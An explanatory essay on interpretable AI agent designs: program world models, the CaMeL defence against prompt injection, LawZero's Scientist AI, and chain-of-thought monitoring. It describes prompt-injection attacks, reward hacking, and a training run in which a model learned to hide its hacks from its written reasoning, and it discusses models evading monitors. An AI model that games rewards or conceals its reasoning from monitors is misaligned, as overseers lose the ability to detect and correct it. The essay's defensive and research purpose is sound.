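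One reader of the proposal objected that harmful code can look innocent. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in code that seems clean. A good entry looks at worst like an honest mistake, such as a loop that runs once too often, so reviewers who want to exclude every trick have to exclude every bug. The same reader suggested strict style rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a fixed upper limit on almost every loop and ban functions that call themselves. Such rules make code much easier to check, but they suit a spacecraft's controller better than a general-purpose agent.

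The proponents mostly set this problem aside. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that they can neglect deep deception by the model that writes the code, and they would keep that model in the laboratory. People would then have a readable program written by an opaque model. How much the model's opacity matters depends on whether it has a reason to hide something in the code and whether reviewers would find it.

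### World models written as programs

A more limited aim is to make the agent's predictions readable. A world model predicts the result of each possible action, so an agent can test a plan before carrying it out. World models are usually neural networks, but a language model can also write one as a program. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), learned world models are accurate but hard to verify. People can inspect, replay and test a program, but each program covers only one environment.

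Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tested the idea in a version of Crafter, a survival game with crafting, combat and hostile zombies. Their system, OneLife, gets a single run through the game, with no rewards or goals. A language model explores and then proposes many small laws in code. Each law has a precondition, such as "the player chooses to move right", and an effect on a few properties, such as the player's position. Because zombies move partly at random, the laws give probabilities. If φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the outcome v, the system combines all the laws that apply as

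p(v) ∝ Πᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ sets how strongly law i affects the prediction, and the system learns it from how well the law predicts what happened. Suppose only one law applies, and it gives a zombie a 0.8 probability of stepping left and 0.2 of stepping right. With a weight of 1, the probability of a left step stays at 0.8. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.94. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the code to know what the model predicts.

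OneLife ranked the true next state of the game higher than a strong earlier method did on 16 of 23 game mechanics. It could also distinguish better strategies from worse ones by simulating them. But Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game to provide everything that determines the next state as structured text, so perception was perfect, as it was for the Atari agents that read objects from the game's memory.

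*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to a set of interactive puzzles. A coding agent maintains its current guess about how a puzzle works as a Python program. The agent is told to check after each change that the program still reproduces everything it has observed. It also tries to replace special cases with simpler general rules. A person can read the guess at any point and see which observations support it.

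However, agreement with past observations doesn't prove that a guess is right. If every locked door so far was red and on the left, "red doors are locked" and "doors on the left are locked" both pass the check. The agent may keep the wrong rule until it reaches a blue door on the left. Reasoning shortcuts have the same weakness, but here a person who reads the rule can notice the mistake before the agent reaches that door.

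Other systems make only part of the prediction readable. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes theories in plain English, such as that water makes seeds grow, and another predicts what happens next with those theories in its prompt. The theories improved predictions in a text game about growing plants and animals. But the second model may not use them, so a reader can't be sure that a given prediction followed from the theory. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* builds its theories as programs, but a network learns the basic operations from observation, so a reader can see how the steps fit together without knowing what each step means.

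Even a perfect world model only predicts the results of actions. If an opaque agent chooses the actions, it can run the program, get the prediction that a door leads into lava, and still go through the door. People can read the reason for an action only if readable code also chooses it, as in the robot planners that check each step before the arm moves.

### A visible plan and a reader without power

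*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which the agent's actions follow from a visible program. It is meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. A privileged language model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, and sends the file. An interpreter then runs the program. To extract information from the notes, the program calls a second, quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text and returns a value such as an email address. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything or add a step to the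 program.

An attacker who has edited the notes can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks every action against human-written security policies. One policy might block sending a confidential file to anyone who doesn't already have access to it, even if the planted text has misled the model.

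On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing such attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It typically used a little under three times as many tokens. These are moderate drawbacks for a guarantee that holds even if the model misbehaves, though the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies.

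The quarantined model acts as the perception module and the program acts as the reasoner. A concept bottleneck model uses the same reasoner every time, while in CaMeL the privileged model, which is itself opaque, writes a new one for each request. A person can read the program before it runs but can't see why the model wrote it that way. If the privileged model misunderstands the request, the interpreter will carry out the wrong plan unless the policies block it. CaMeL also struggles when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, because the privileged model has to write the plan without reading the email. Some harm can occur without the agent taking any action. For example, the quarantined model could leave the penalty clause out of a contract summary, and the user might then sign the contract.

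### Explicit statements with a neural estimator

The nonprofit LawZero proposes a system called Scientist AI in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor. The readable part of the system would be the statements given to the Predictor, which are written in ordinary language. For each statement, the Predictor outputs the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the output might be 0.05.

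The Predictor's training data separates facts from claims. Measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of programs count as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record of who said something and in what context. If a drug company announces that its new pill is safe, the data contains the fact that the company said so. "The pill is safe" becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and which the Predictor must estimate from other evidence. An ordinary language model learns to continue the company's announcement in the same style, which LawZero wants to avoid.

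The Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, determines whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The Scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of a listed harm if the user gets this answer and if the user gets none. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the Scaffold withholds it. People can read the list of harms, the threshold and the code that compares the probabilities. LawZero would also put any goal-directed behaviour in such code.

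LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". This is true of the statements and their probabilities, and people can later compare many forecasts with what happened. The exception is how the network calculates a probability such as 0.05 from a statement, which nobody can read. Another component, the Explainer, would give reasons in words. Unless the Predictor calculates its probability from those reasons, they are post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense and may not describe the calculation.

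LawZero's argument for safety therefore depends less on readability than on training. The training signal must not depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor answers, so the Predictor is never rewarded for making its own forecasts come true. LawZero has a mathematical result that bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor, but says the assumptions behind the proposal still need empirical testing. The design also has a weakness, because the Predictor estimates both the answer and the danger of giving it. If it doesn't understand a poison, it may misjudge both.

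### Written chains of thought

Even without these designs, developers have something to read, because current agents usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) likens this text to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why the text is informative. The first is that a model can do only so much before it has to write something down, a limit that also applies to Steerling. The second is that models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

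Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful way to detect misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. This kind of monitoring does not require anyone to choose concepts or write rules.

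But an agent with a chain of thought can write one plan and carry out another, or leave out its real reason. Much of its thinking can happen in the layers that run before each word appears, as in Steerling. By contrast, CaMeL's interpreter executes the program that people can read, and a bird classifier computes the species from the displayed concepts.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In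 a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning is the likely cause.

If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end. On that basis, the number that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that read each case closely could still have caught nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end. An engineer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had increased. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A year and a half earlier, *CoT Monitoring* had similarly found that a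 little training pressure on the reasoning improved behaviour, but too much taught models to hide their intentions.

Both of Korbak's reasons have since weakened. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to a benchmark that measures how well models can control their own chains of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models, and nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model that can control its reasoning on request may also be able to keep things out of it.

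The limit on how much a model can do in one step may be loosening too. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Hashim and Kahn, September 2026) covers reports that OpenAI built its Astra model with recurrent depth. Such a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more computation that doesn't appear in the text. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the model could solve hard competition mathematics without writing anything down. OpenAI had not confirmed that it made the model's reasoning less visible in exchange for greater capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI does acknowledge that Astra's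 reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Pachocki also thinks that monitoring chains of thought is gradually becoming less effective, according to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*.

### The dispute over scaling

Critics of readable agents doubt that any list of concepts can cover an open world. A car without a concept for fallen trees will handle one badly, and a general-purpose agent will meet things that nobody has named. The usual reply is that the list no longer has to be fixed. A coding agent can add a new kind of object to its program, and *OPINE-World* (2026) prioritizes exploring where the agent's ontology, its list of the kinds of things that exist, turns out to be wrong. Scientist AI accepts any statement that can be put into words. This answers the complaint about coverage, but the new concepts are hard to test. A new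 name has no guaranteed meaning, as Wentworth argued about symbols in general, and 126 labelled images weren't enough to ground 21 driving concepts. When an agent invents concepts while it works, people won't have labelled examples of each one.

A harder objection concerns concepts that take reasoning to perceive. Suppose an agent must not pass on a seller's claim if the seller is lying, and a used-car dealer writes that a car has never had an accident. To output "is lying: yes", the perception module has to find the repair records, work out whether the dealer had seen them, and consider what the dealer would gain. The module has then done most of the reasoning, and the readable rule only acts on its answer. This contradicts the first premise of the safety argument, that the perception module only recognises things.

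Designers can respond by having the network report smaller facts, such as "the dealer denies any accident", "a record shows a replaced door" and "the dealer signed that record", and letting a readable rule combine them. This works for used cars if the designers have anticipated that subject. LawZero's separation of claims from facts supplies such smaller facts for any subject, since it always records who said what, but the network must again judge truth and motive.

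CaMeL instead lets its quarantined model reason freely, because safety depends on what the model can do with its conclusions. If the model wrongly decides that the dealer is honest, the policies can still stop the agent from paying a deposit without the user's approval. For general-purpose agents, restricting what the model can do seems more realistic than requiring a perception module that never reasons. But this protects against harmful actions much better than against bad advice, and the designers have to know in advance which actions are harmful.

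Size is a problem even if every line is readable. Proponents of constructability estimate that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that is 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's macOS. They take this as a sign that a program with human-like knowledge is possible. At one concept a minute, 1,000 full-time reviewers could read such a program in about a month. But many of the worst bugs come from interactions between parts that work well separately, and 10 million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs.

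Proponents reply that they would divide the program into modules with narrow connections and test them heavily. They cite SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. They would also have language models write tests and review changes. This reduces the work for people but makes the result depend on opaque reviewers, which may miss the same tricks as the opaque model that wrote the program or, if they are copies of it, deliberately leave them unreported. CaMeL's programs are short enough for one person to read because each covers a single request and the agent's general knowledge stays in the networks.

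Finally, readable agents have to compete with opaque ones. The published tests of readable designs cover one flower, a survival game with perfect perception, and office tasks that took nearly three times the usual number of tokens. End-to-end agents built on models such as Astra already work on mathematics, programming and many other tasks. If the reports about Astra are right, at least one leading developer has accepted less visible reasoning in return for more capability. The proponents of constructability say a central crux is whether plain or hybrid code can ever match systems such as AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Their plan also needs an international agreement to keep powerful opaque models inside laboratories, and they concede that this looks unstable.

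CaMeL is in a better position, because it uses ordinary language models and should improve as they do. A bank may well accept a task completion rate seven points lower if strangers can no longer redirect its payments by email. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's chain of thought, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding what to train and release. Pachocki was a co-author, so the debate over Astra is an early test of whether developers will give something up to keep chains of thought monitorable.

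LawZero partly avoids the competition by proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' agents. A guardrail only has to estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm, rather than write software or run a company itself. Estimating harm may be easier than thinking of the action. But if the agent is much more capable than its guardrail, it may propose actions whose dangers the guardrail can't foresee, and a readable 0.01 probability of harm would then give people false reassurance.
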